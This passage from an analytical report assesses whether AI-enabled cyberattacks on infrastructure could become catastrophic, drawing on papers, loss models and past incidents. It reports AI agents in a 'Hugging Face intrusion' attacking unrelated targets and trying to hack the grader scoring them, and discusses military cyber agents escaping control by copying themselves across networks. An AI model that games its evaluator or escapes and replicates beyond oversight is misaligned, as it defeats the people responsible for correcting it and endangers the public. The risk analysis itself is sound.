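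| Attackers do not return | 100 million | 60 | 100% | 6 billion |
| None of the conditions holds | 5 million | 3 | 30% | 4.5 million |

Removing one condition cuts the harm by a factor of 3 to 20, and removing all of them cuts it by a factor of 4,000.

Deaths would fall even more steeply than the figures in the table. People in rich countries use well over 100 litres of water a day each and drink only two or three, so a 30% shortage would kill hardly anyone. If staff could supply even a tenth of the normal amount by hand, they might keep nearly everybody alive. Most people can also get through three days on bottled and stored water, but not two months. Hospitals are an exception, because a few hours without power can kill some patients.

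The conditions also affect one another. If the country has enough specialists to rebuild four regions at a time, and each region takes 12 days, the last of the twenty regions waits 60 days to get its water back. A region hit alone would wait only 12. An attack on one region would therefore do much less than a twentieth of the harm, because the repairs would also be faster.

AI would probably help attackers most by letting them hit many targets and attack them again. Power stations and waterworks differ from one another, so a human team needs time to study each one, whereas many copies of an AI system could study them in parallel. Repair time depends more on what equipment is damaged. Engineers can reinstall software in days, but a large transformer that has burnt out may take a year or more to replace. An AI system that understood a plant well might choose the damage that was hardest to fix,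 but it could only damage equipment that software can break. Whether operators can switch to manual control depends on the equipment they bought and the staff they trained years earlier.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) recommend measures against particular conditions in the list. They advise operators to divide their networks into separate segments, so that an intruder in a water treatment plant cannot move on to the power grid, and to keep manual controls that local staff can use when nobody trusts the computers. They also advise governments to maintain non-digital backups, such as paper copies of vital records and manual signalling. This advice is not new, but according to Dubber and Lazar, operators often ignore it because of the cost or because they trust their outer defences. They give no figure for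 how many operators lack a fallback, although the danger of a direct collapse depends heavily on that number.

The worst row of the table describes a disaster in one country. To affect 10% of the world's population, which is Grey and Segerie's standard for a catastrophe, attackers would have to do the same in about eight such countries at once, despite differences in equipment and in the languages on control screens. They could get round these differences only through a common-mode failure, if the countries all relied on the same supplier or the same flawed software. The catastrophe would become existential only if something also stopped the survivors from rebuilding.

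### Military agents that nobody can recall

Dubber and Lazar focus on Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs), AI systems that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they argue that states will build them and that one could escape human control.

Many states already use cyber weapons to attack or threaten infrastructure, because the prospect of civilian deaths puts pressure on an opponent's government. Militaries would therefore probably design AI cyber agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. That would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect these incentives to push states into using agents before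 fully testing them.

A dead hand, a weapon designed to act when no one is left to give orders, is especially worrying. Most weapon designers want a reliable way to call their weapons back. The makers of a dead hand would have less reason than other designers to include one, because an enemy might learn to send the recall command.

A military might lose control of an agent during an operation, or the agent might copy itself out of the laboratory beforehand. Dubber and Lazar liken a rogue armed drone to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software doesn't have these limits. If the agent had spread copies of itself across many networks, defenders would have to find every copy, because any that survived could produce more. Dubber and Lazar suggest that removing it completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

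None of this requires a superintelligent system, which makes the argument easier to assess than most accounts of loss of control. Dubber and Lazar criticise earlier work, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for leaving the mechanism of harm vague. They admit that their own mechanism was incomplete in 2025. AI systems could help with each stage of an attack, but nobody had shown that one could reliably direct a whole operation. Running a single large model across scattered machines was also slow and depended on good connections, though they expected well-funded states to solve this within a few years. The gap in directing a whole operation had narrowed by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together without being told to, but surviving for months on stolen machines is a separate ability.

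This paper also sets a fairly low threshold for "catastrophic". It uses the definition of the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people, less than a quarter of the Delphi study's threshold of a million.

One of three objections that Dubber and Lazar answer is that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, since they mishandle unfamiliar situations and an enemy can feed them false information. They reply that computer networks are unusually easy for a machine to read, because every message follows a fixed format and carries labels. They add that two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage even though they could not adapt.

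This reply is only partly convincing. The worms prove that unintelligent software can spread out of control, but they did one simple thing everywhere and caused far less damage than the $100 billion in the Delphi study's definition. An agent that wanted to cut off a city's water would have to work out what each pump does and what happens when it stops, which it couldn't learn from the labels on network messages. Dubber and Lazar also recommend luring these agents into decoy systems, which would work only if the agents were easy to fool. They do accept that the objection "cannot be dismissed".

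Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice them being copied. Dubber and Lazar point to four cases, including the breach of the health insurer Anthem and a 2024 leak at the phone company AT&T, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network and nobody detected it in time. They also argue that an agent could put full copies of itself only on powerful machines that nobody was watching, and leave very small programs elsewhere.

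The cases show that one-off transfers of stolen data can escape notice, but an AI system has to keep running, which takes processing power that somebody pays for and may eventually notice is missing. The claim about dispersal is also weaker if there are only a few full copies. If only 50,000 sites in the world could run one, defenders would have to search those sites rather than the "billions of potentially vulnerable devices" that make the agent sound impossible to remove. The small programs left on other machines would be ordinary malicious software. Under these conditions, an agent might well hide for months, but it is much less plausible that it could hide permanently.

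States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but Dubber and Lazar argue that a ban on these cyber weapons would be harder to enforce. Cyber weapons, they say, are cheap and easy to deny, and inspection is difficult because an exploit loses its value once its owner reveals it. Code also spreads more easily than uranium. When a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals soon began using them. A ban might also make defenders complacent.

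Dubber and Lazar are probably right that nobody could verify a total ban and that criminals would ignore one. A narrower agreement could still help, because they themselves blame states for the rush to deploy untested agents. They mention that nuclear-armed states have publicly said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. A similar promise never to build an automatic cyber retaliation system would also be hard to verify, but it would address the most dangerous case, and a government might keep the promise because it feared for its own networks. The suggestion about complacency is a guess.

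If such an agent escaped, it would meet two of the four conditions for collapse, because it could attack many places and keep returning. Dubber and Lazar say much less about why the damage would take months to repair. Their argument supports prolonged disruption better than it supports mass death.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

The most prominent warning of 2026 concerns a similar danger on a much shorter timescale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published it on 12 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

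*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. AI is increasingly speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face intrusion has convinced Amodei that systems can already go badly wrong. In his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to build a lasting botnet that controlled "the entire internet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

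Amodei is worried about what a swarm would be able to do at some point between March and September 2027. He gives no probability that a swarm will do it, and the passage doesn't mention deaths. Damage of $200 billion would pass the thresholds of the Delphi study and OpenAI's framework, but it is 2% of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind. An Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times gave the figure as "billions of dollars", which on its own would meet neither of the lower thresholds. According to the report, such attacks might reach electrical grids, water systems and banks and could kill people, but might not end humanity.

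Amodei treats cyber risk as the first in a series of dangers. In June 2026 he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that advanced AI could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. He believed that biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI autonomy not long after.

Security specialists quoted in the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) were sceptical of the botnet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show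 how to get from the concept to reality. The Associated Press found experts who said much the same.

Dhamani's question exposes a gap in the warning, but the damage Amodei describes doesn't depend on the answer. If an attack cost a million companies $200,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, even with most of the internet still working. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Axios that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions very quickly could be disruptive. Neither endorsed the claim that swarms could take over the internet, but their comments make it more plausible that swarms could cause very large losses without doing so.

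Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called AI agents' need for expensive computing "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet runs almost free of charge on other people's devices. If attackers run their agents on a commercial model, the company that sells it can watch for abuse and cut them off, while attackers who use an openly available model have to pay for the computers.

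The cost of computing limits an attack more when more of the machines run AI. If an agent cost $1 an hour, a million agents would cost $24 million a day, which few criminals could afford, but a thousand agents controlling a million ordinary hacked devices would cost $24,000 a day. An escaped system might also steal computing power, as Dubber and Lazar imagine, although the owners might then discover it. Sabin reports that hackers have already avoided commercial controls in a number of cases, by switching to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

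Sabin also points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off, so a released product may not behave the same way. This offers less reassurance about systems that companies test internally, or about open models whose users can remove the safeguards.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection is separate from whether a botnet could spread as Amodei describes.

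The essay gives no calculation for its 6–12 month range. The range seems to be based on one incident and an expectation of rapid progress, so it deserves less weight than the general point that a more capable swarm would do more damage.

### If attackers and defenders both improve

The warning concerns attackers, but defenders will have better tools too. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Whether this helps defenders more than AI helps attackers is a question about the offence–defence balance.

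In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software. In each model, as both sides invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For an invasion, the intuition is that a small army cannot guard a long border, so a small invading force can find a gap. If both armies become large enough, the defender can fill every gap.

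In a simplified version of the software case, a program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any particular flaw. The defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers get in if they find at least one that the defenders missed, which has a probability of 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]¹⁰. In the last column of the table, each repair has only an 80% chance of reaching a particular plant in time.

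| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers get in if every repair arrives | Attackers get in if 80% of repairs arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the attackers rarely find anything. If each side finds about 50%, the attackers almost always have a flaw to use, because the defenders have found a different half. If each side finds 99%, the defenders have found nearly all the flaws. AI makes the search cheaper for both sides, which has the same effect as extra investment, so it could raise the danger for some years and then lower it.

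In the last column, where a fifth of repairs never arrive, finding more flaws hardly helps the defenders, and the safer period at the bottom of the table disappears. A web browser that updates itself overnight is close to the middle column. Many industrial control systems are closer to the last one, because they stay in use for decades and operators dislike shutting down a plant to install new software. AI could therefore make waterworks less safe even while it makes phones safer.

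The model assumes that the two sides invest equally and that the number of flaws is fixed, but programmers who use AI may write far more software and so add new flaws. It also leaves out early access. A company that gives defenders a new AI model a few months before anyone else could help them through the worst part of the curve. And it covers only whether attackers get in. The harm they do afterwards depends on the conditions in the water example, and a manual fallback protects people even if attackers get in every time.

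### Attacks that trigger another catastrophe

A cyberattack that does little damage itself could still start a nuclear war. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Matthijs Maas and two co-authors judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe, because they were hard to produce in sufficient numbers and could not compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. They thought using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons systems was much more dangerous, since the weapons already exist and AI could make escalation more likely.

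A cyberattack could help start a nuclear war. Intruders in an early-warning system might cause a false alarm or hide a real attack. A state that found hackers spying on its command network might think an enemy was about to disable its missiles, and feel pressure to use them first. Or a government might wrongly blame a rival for a blackout and retaliate. Investigators can take weeks to work out who carried out a cyberattack, while a long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour.

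The Los Angeles Times report describes a more reassuring 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if militaries gave AI a role in the chain of decisions, or if AI gained unauthorised access.

Those safeguards protect well against a machine launching a missile, but less well against a president giving a valid order because of false information. The second danger depends on human judgement in a crisis, as it did during the Cold War, and AI would add to it mainly by making confusing attacks more frequent. This route would take much less hacking ability than causing a collapse directly, but it would also require a crisis, a misreading and a decision to fire.

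Attackers could also steal an advanced AI model. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers and block dangerous requests, but thieves who copied the model could remove those protections. The theft itself might harm nobody, and the victim's losses would be small compared with the thresholds for catastrophe. Its importance would depend on what the model could help the thieves do, such as design a pathogen, and on whether a similar model was already freely available. If not, the thieves' advantage would last only until an equally capable open model was released.

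### Attacks as a constant strain

In the accumulative view, the effect of an attack depends on whether society recovers before the next one. Suppose a group of hospitals needs ten weeks to recover from an attack, and attacks come every twelve weeks. The hospitals return to normal each time, with two weeks to spare. If AI increases the frequency of attacks by half, they come every eight weeks, and each arrives before the hospitals have recovered from the last. Unfinished repairs then accumulate, even though no single attack is worse than before.

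A moderate rise in attacks could therefore matter a great deal near the point where recovery stops keeping up, but hardly at all elsewhere. The hospitals would also respond, perhaps by hiring more staff, using AI to restore their systems faster, or giving up the services that attackers hit most often. If recovery time fell from ten weeks to seven, the backlog would disappear. To show that cyberattacks are wearing a society down, researchers would need evidence that recovery is taking longer or remaining incomplete, which a count of attacks does not measure.

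### What extinction would require

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers what it would take for AI to wipe out humanity. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective and control the physical systems that could cause it. It would also need to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding its plans, and to keep operating without human maintenance.

Hacking helps most with gaining control over physical systems, but it is not enough even for that. For example, someone who breaks into a laboratory's computers still has no pathogen. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, someone creates the pathogen in a laboratory and delivers it to several places, from which it infects large populations. The researchers expected humans, not an autonomous AI, to oversee and carry out the attack. Stolen passwords and forged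 messages could help an AI system deceive the people it needed, but it would have to keep many people deceived for a long time.

The Hugging Face agents provide little evidence of the required objective either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. An AI system could kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. It would probably leave survivors, though, unless it had a reason to pursue people on remote islands and in places with their own wells and farms, who depend least on the systems that a cyberattack can disable.

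The most serious obstacle for a cyberattack is the need to operate without people. An AI system running on a botnet could cause a blackout in one country and continue from machines in another, but a worldwide blackout would shut down most of the machines it runs on. Data centres have backup generators, but they usually have enough fuel for only a few days before they need a delivery. To outlast humanity, the system would have to run power stations, replace broken parts and eventually make its own chips, using robots to do the work that people had done.

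## What past cyberattacks cost and what loss models project

No known cyberattack has come close to killing a million people or costing $100 billion, the Delphi study's two numerical thresholds for a catastrophe. The costliest so far caused about $10 billion in damage. Forecasts of a cyber catastrophe therefore extrapolate from smaller events, and they are credible only if whatever limited the damage in those events could fail in a future attack.

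### Blackouts, worms and a faulty update

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The SANS Institute and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The hackers had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier through infected email attachments. They stole passwords, studied the control systems and then opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. They also destroyed the software in devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

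Power returned within about six hours because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. If each customer was a household of three, people lost at most about 170,000 person-days of electricity. In the imaginary water disaster in the previous section, people lost 18 billion person-days of water, about 100,000 times as much.

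A later attack on heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lasted longer but reached fewer people. Le Décodeur's *FrostyGoop* (2024) describes how, in January 2024, attackers got in through a router exposed to the internet and made industrial controllers report false readings, which shut off the heat to more than 600 apartment buildings. Dragos, the security company that analysed the malicious software, found that repairs took almost two days.

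The two worms of 2017 spread much further. WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, halted the worm on its first day, partly by luck. He registered an unused web address he had found in its code, not knowing that the worm would stop whenever that address answered. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would have left that check out. A widely quoted estimate of the worldwide cost is $4 billion.

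NotPetya followed six weeks later. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program many companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. It spread from Ukrainian offices through the worldwide networks of multinational firms. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to get their files back. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and lost up to $300 million. The only surviving copy of the records that controlled access to its network was in its Ghana office, which a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived. Without that copy, recovery might have taken far longer. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

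The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident, not an attack. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Nearly all the machines were working again within ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

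This accident reached many times more machines than WannaCry did, in little more than an hour. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have wiped the disks instead of crashing the machines. NotPetya did roughly this through a much smaller supplier. But the 8.5 million machines affected by the accident were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers.

### Harm to patients

In June 2024 criminals encrypted the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals could no longer match blood to patients quickly, so they used type O, which most people can receive. This contributed to a national shortage. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures, and some services took months to return to normal. Synnovis estimated its own costs at about £33 million.

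A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigators listed a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors. Very ill patients usually die for more than one reason, so few cases will be clearer than this one, and a count of confirmed deaths probably misses most of the deaths that attacks help to cause.

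*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate comes from comparing hospitals before and after an attack with hospitals that were not attacked. It excludes patients without Medicare and people who died because an ambulance had to drive further. Even ten times the upper estimate would be fewer than 700 deaths in six years.

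### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, most of them supermarkets. Commercial freezers regularly warm their coils to melt the ice on them. To spoil the food, the attackers started these defrosting cycles with no time limit, raised the defrosting temperature and switched off the alarms on the temperature sensors, according to Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados*. French cyber and intelligence agencies reported at least 15 fires in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), and prosecutors counted about 20.

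French finance minister Roland Lescure told parliament that the attack had hit about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets and that the food supply was not at risk. The chain Coopérative U reported problems at 80 of its 2,000 stores, most of which kept their food cold, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*.

There is no official total for the losses from the cyberattack on French supermarkets. UA.News' *Cyberattack hits hundreds of supermarkets in France* reports that Intermarché's chief executive thought they could reach tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day. Linternaute's *Cyberattaque contre des supermarchés* reports losses of €50,000 and €220,000 at two stores in the Alsatian town of Haguenau. If losses at all 700 sites had matched one or the other of these figures, the total would be €35 million or €154 million. The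 lower total is more plausible, since many stores saved their stock.

The attack did not need much skill. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. The head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed weak passwords and refrigerators that anyone could reach from the internet. A few days before the attack, the company IPinfo found 1,331 control panels online in France for equipment made by the Danish company Danfoss, more than in the rest of the world combined. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* reports that 85% of them ran software with known flaws and that most had been online for at least six months. By 14 October only 316 were still reachable.

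This was a common-mode failure, since rival chains had bought from the same supplier. But the attackers also hit controllers sold under the Dixell and Copeland brands, so the shared weakness was partly the practice of connecting refrigerators to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains that stores do this so that technicians can work remotely, and because European rules require them to keep timestamped temperature records. Regulation and cost-cutting can therefore give a country's companies a common weakness even if they use different products.

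The number of exposed machines also limits how large a repeat could be. The security company Forescout found nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems online in the week before 2 November. If attackers had destroyed €220,000 of food at each, the loss would have been €1.1 billion, about a hundredth of the Delphi study's threshold. Other brands would add to that total, and losing refrigerated medical supplies would matter more than their price suggests. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and affected refrigerators at French blood banks, where staff had to move some of the blood, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*.

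France took a month to name a culprit. On 4 November two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed the European attacks. *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) treated the claim as unproven. Five days later the French agencies attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Their evidence included traces of Farsi on the machines used in the attack, and the use of those machines to look for other industrial equipment with methods that the unit had used since April. Iran rejects the accusation, and the French agencies did not say who was behind the November wave. If the French agencies are right, a government under pressure to retaliate within days would have had only a confident claim from the wrong group, which adds to the danger of escalation described in the previous section.

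Nobody has shown that AI played a part in the attacks. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reported that in early November investigators had not said whether it did. CERT-FR's later account describes an ordinary scanning tool and does not mention AI. A technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change per second, but a simple script can do that. Specialists cited in UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets* thought traditional methods were most likely. They also expected AI to make such attacks faster and cheaper, but AI can't add much skill to an attack a teenager could carry out. It could make more difference by helping the same people attack equipment they don't yet understand.

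Iranian hackers have already targeted systems whose failure would be more dangerous. On the night of the supermarket attack, the same attackers reached controllers at small French hydroelectric plants, with only moderate effects. In July 2026 American agencies warned of similar intrusions into water, energy and local government systems. These had caused disruption and financial loss "in a few cases", according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

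### How far the losses fall short

The table's last column shows how many times larger each loss would have to be to reach the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold.

| Event | What the victims shared | Time until most services returned | Estimated loss | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Little beyond similar control systems | 6 hours | No reliable figure | – |
| WannaCry, 2017 | An unrepaired flaw in Windows | Days | $4 billion | 25 times |
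| NotPetya, 2017 | Accounting software, then company networks | 10 days at Maersk | $10 billion | 10 times |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A security product | Up to 10 days | $5.4 billion (large US companies only) | 19 times |
| Synnovis, 2024 | A blood-testing company | Months | £33 million (Synnovis only) | Over 2,000 times |
| French refrigerators, 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Days | Tens of millions of euros | About 1,000 times or more |

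NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, an amount Bostrom and Ćirković considered clearly too small for a global catastrophe. That exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's AI law, but the law covers only harm involving advanced AI.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year. That total would exceed the Delphi study's threshold, but few people would say that the world is living through a catastrophe, because the losses are spread across a huge number of victims and most of them recover. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the total would matter only if societies were recovering less fully each time.

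The costliest events spread through software that many organisations shared, and technicians could undo the damage by reinstalling the software. The attacks on physical services reached fewer people, and staff could often restore the service by hand. An attack that spread as widely as CrowdStrike's update and did physical damage, such as burning out transformers, would be much worse than anything in the table. The French attack combined wide reach and physical damage on a small scale, destroying food and starting fires at hundreds of sites, but the equipment was unusually easy to reach and the food was easy to replace.

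### Why sceptics expected this record

Several scholars of war predicted that cyberattacks would remain limited. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, force an opponent to do something and serve a political purpose. He wrote that no cyberattack had met all three conditions, and he classed the political ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. The French foreign ministry described the refrigerator attack as the first cyber campaign on French soil carried out purely for sabotage, which fits his scheme well. But Rid's argument is about the meaning of "war", and sabotage could in principle kill a great many people.

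Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyber damage is usually temporary, so an attacker gains little from it unless soldiers take advantage of the disruption. He also argued that threatening a cyberattack doesn't work well, because describing the attack helps the opponent prevent it. Russia's behaviour since 2022 supports him. Although Russia has skilled hackers, it has blacked out Ukrainian cities mainly with missiles and drones.

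In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argued that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity (how much damage they do) and control (whether the damage happens where and when they want it). This is because they depend on systems that other people built and have to avoid discovery while they work. An attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 kept control, but spent months preparing for a six-hour blackout. NotPetya did far more damage but got out of control, and its victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft.

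AI might loosen this trade-off, because many copies of an AI system working in parallel could shorten the months of preparation. Attackers might also rehearse on a simulated power station to find out what their commands would do. They would still have to learn how the real station differs from the simulation, and many agents exploring live networks would leave more traces for defenders to find. AI therefore seems more likely to improve speed and intensity than control.

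Maschmeyer gives good reasons why cyberattacks make poor tools of policy, but his argument is not very reassuring about catastrophic risk. The most expensive attack on record was one that its makers failed to control. Control matters to a state that wants to coerce a neighbour without hurting its own companies, but it matters much less to a terrorist group and is irrelevant for an automatic retaliation system of the kind that Dubber and Lazar fear.

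Ten years of ransomware and sabotage are also a poor guide to a conflict in which the most capable attackers don't hold back, as they mostly have so far. Countries that could seriously damage one another's power grids have usually been at peace or have feared retaliation. ANSSI (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, says the country is preparing for a massive increase in attacks that would do lasting damage to its most critical infrastructure while its forces were fighting abroad.

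### How loss models extrapolate

Insurers have to estimate losses that have never happened. One method is to fit a curve to past losses and extend it. A common choice is a power law, in which the yearly frequency of losses above some amount *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ × (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

Here *f*₀ is the known frequency of losses above a smaller amount *x*₀, and α (alpha) controls how quickly frequency falls as losses get larger. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are one-tenth as frequent.

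Suppose an event costing at least $10 billion happens once every ten years, which roughly matches the record since NotPetya. The table shows the average wait for larger events for three illustrative values of α.

| Loss of at least | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| $100 billion | 32 years | 100 years | 320 years |
| $1 trillion | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
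| $10 trillion | 320 years | 10,000 years | 320,000 years |

The columns differ by a factor of 1,000 in the bottom row, yet the past decade provides little evidence for choosing between them. The probability of ten years with no $100 billion event is 73% if α is 0.5, 90% if it is 1 and 97% if it is 1.5. Even if a $100 billion attack were expected about once in 32 years, it would not be surprising that none has happened yet. A short record is therefore weak evidence for or against rare extremes.

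If AI doubled the frequency of attacks of every size, every waiting time in the table would halve. If it made large attacks easier in particular, so that α fell from 1.5 to 1, the wait for a trillion-dollar event would fall from 10,000 years to 1,000. Whether AI removes the obstacles to very large attacks therefore matters more than whether it makes ordinary attacks more common. The curve is fitted to cases in which technicians reinstalled software, so it can't show whether attackers could destroy equipment that takes a year to replace.

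In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used extreme value statistics to estimate that companies' extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A loss of that size could bankrupt a company, but it is a fortieth of the Delphi study's threshold. The IMF was more worried that an attack on a bank or payment system could spread through the financial system as people lost confidence, though it acknowledged that no cyber incident had yet done so.

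Insurers also write scenarios, which start from how an attack would cause damage instead of from a statistical curve. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, described malicious software that damaged 50 generators in the northeastern United States and left 93 million people without power. The estimated cost was $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. *Business Blackout* placed the scenario within the range of once-in-200-years events that insurers must be able to survive. A yearly chance of 1 in 200 adds up to about 5% over a decade. However, the 1-in-200 figure is a judgement about which events insurers should prepare for, since nobody has observed a grid for long enough to measure how often such an event happens.

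In October 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a larger scenario, in which an attack on a major payment system disrupts business around the world. They estimated how far world output would fall below its expected path in total over five years. The shortfall was $2.2 trillion in the mildest of three versions and $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. That average exceeds the thresholds in the Delphi study and OpenAI's framework, and the most extreme version also exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of $10 trillion.

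The weighted average is higher than the loss in the mildest version, so it must be an average over cases in which the attack has already happened, not a forecast. It also implies that the modellers gave the extreme version a weight of at most about 9%, because any more would have pushed the average above $3.5 trillion even if the middle version were no worse than the mildest. The yearly risk of a $16 trillion loss is that weight multiplied by the chance of the attack itself in a given year. If that chance were 1% (an invented figure), the yearly risk of the extreme loss would be less than 1 in 1,000.

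The weighted loss is 350 times that of NotPetya, so most of it depends on assumptions about how long payments would fail and how people would react. Much of the lost output would come back if shops could take cash and customers only delayed their purchases by a week, but not if companies went bankrupt before the system recovered or people stopped trusting their banks. The scenario is useful for identifying such risks, but past attacks offer little evidence about how likely they are.

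### A model of what AI adds

Murray and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is how much AI increases the damage that attackers would do anyway. They chose nine scenarios, with help from four cybersecurity experts, to represent the range of possible attacks. The scenarios include ransomware and infrastructure disruption, and the attackers are at different levels on a scale that runs from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

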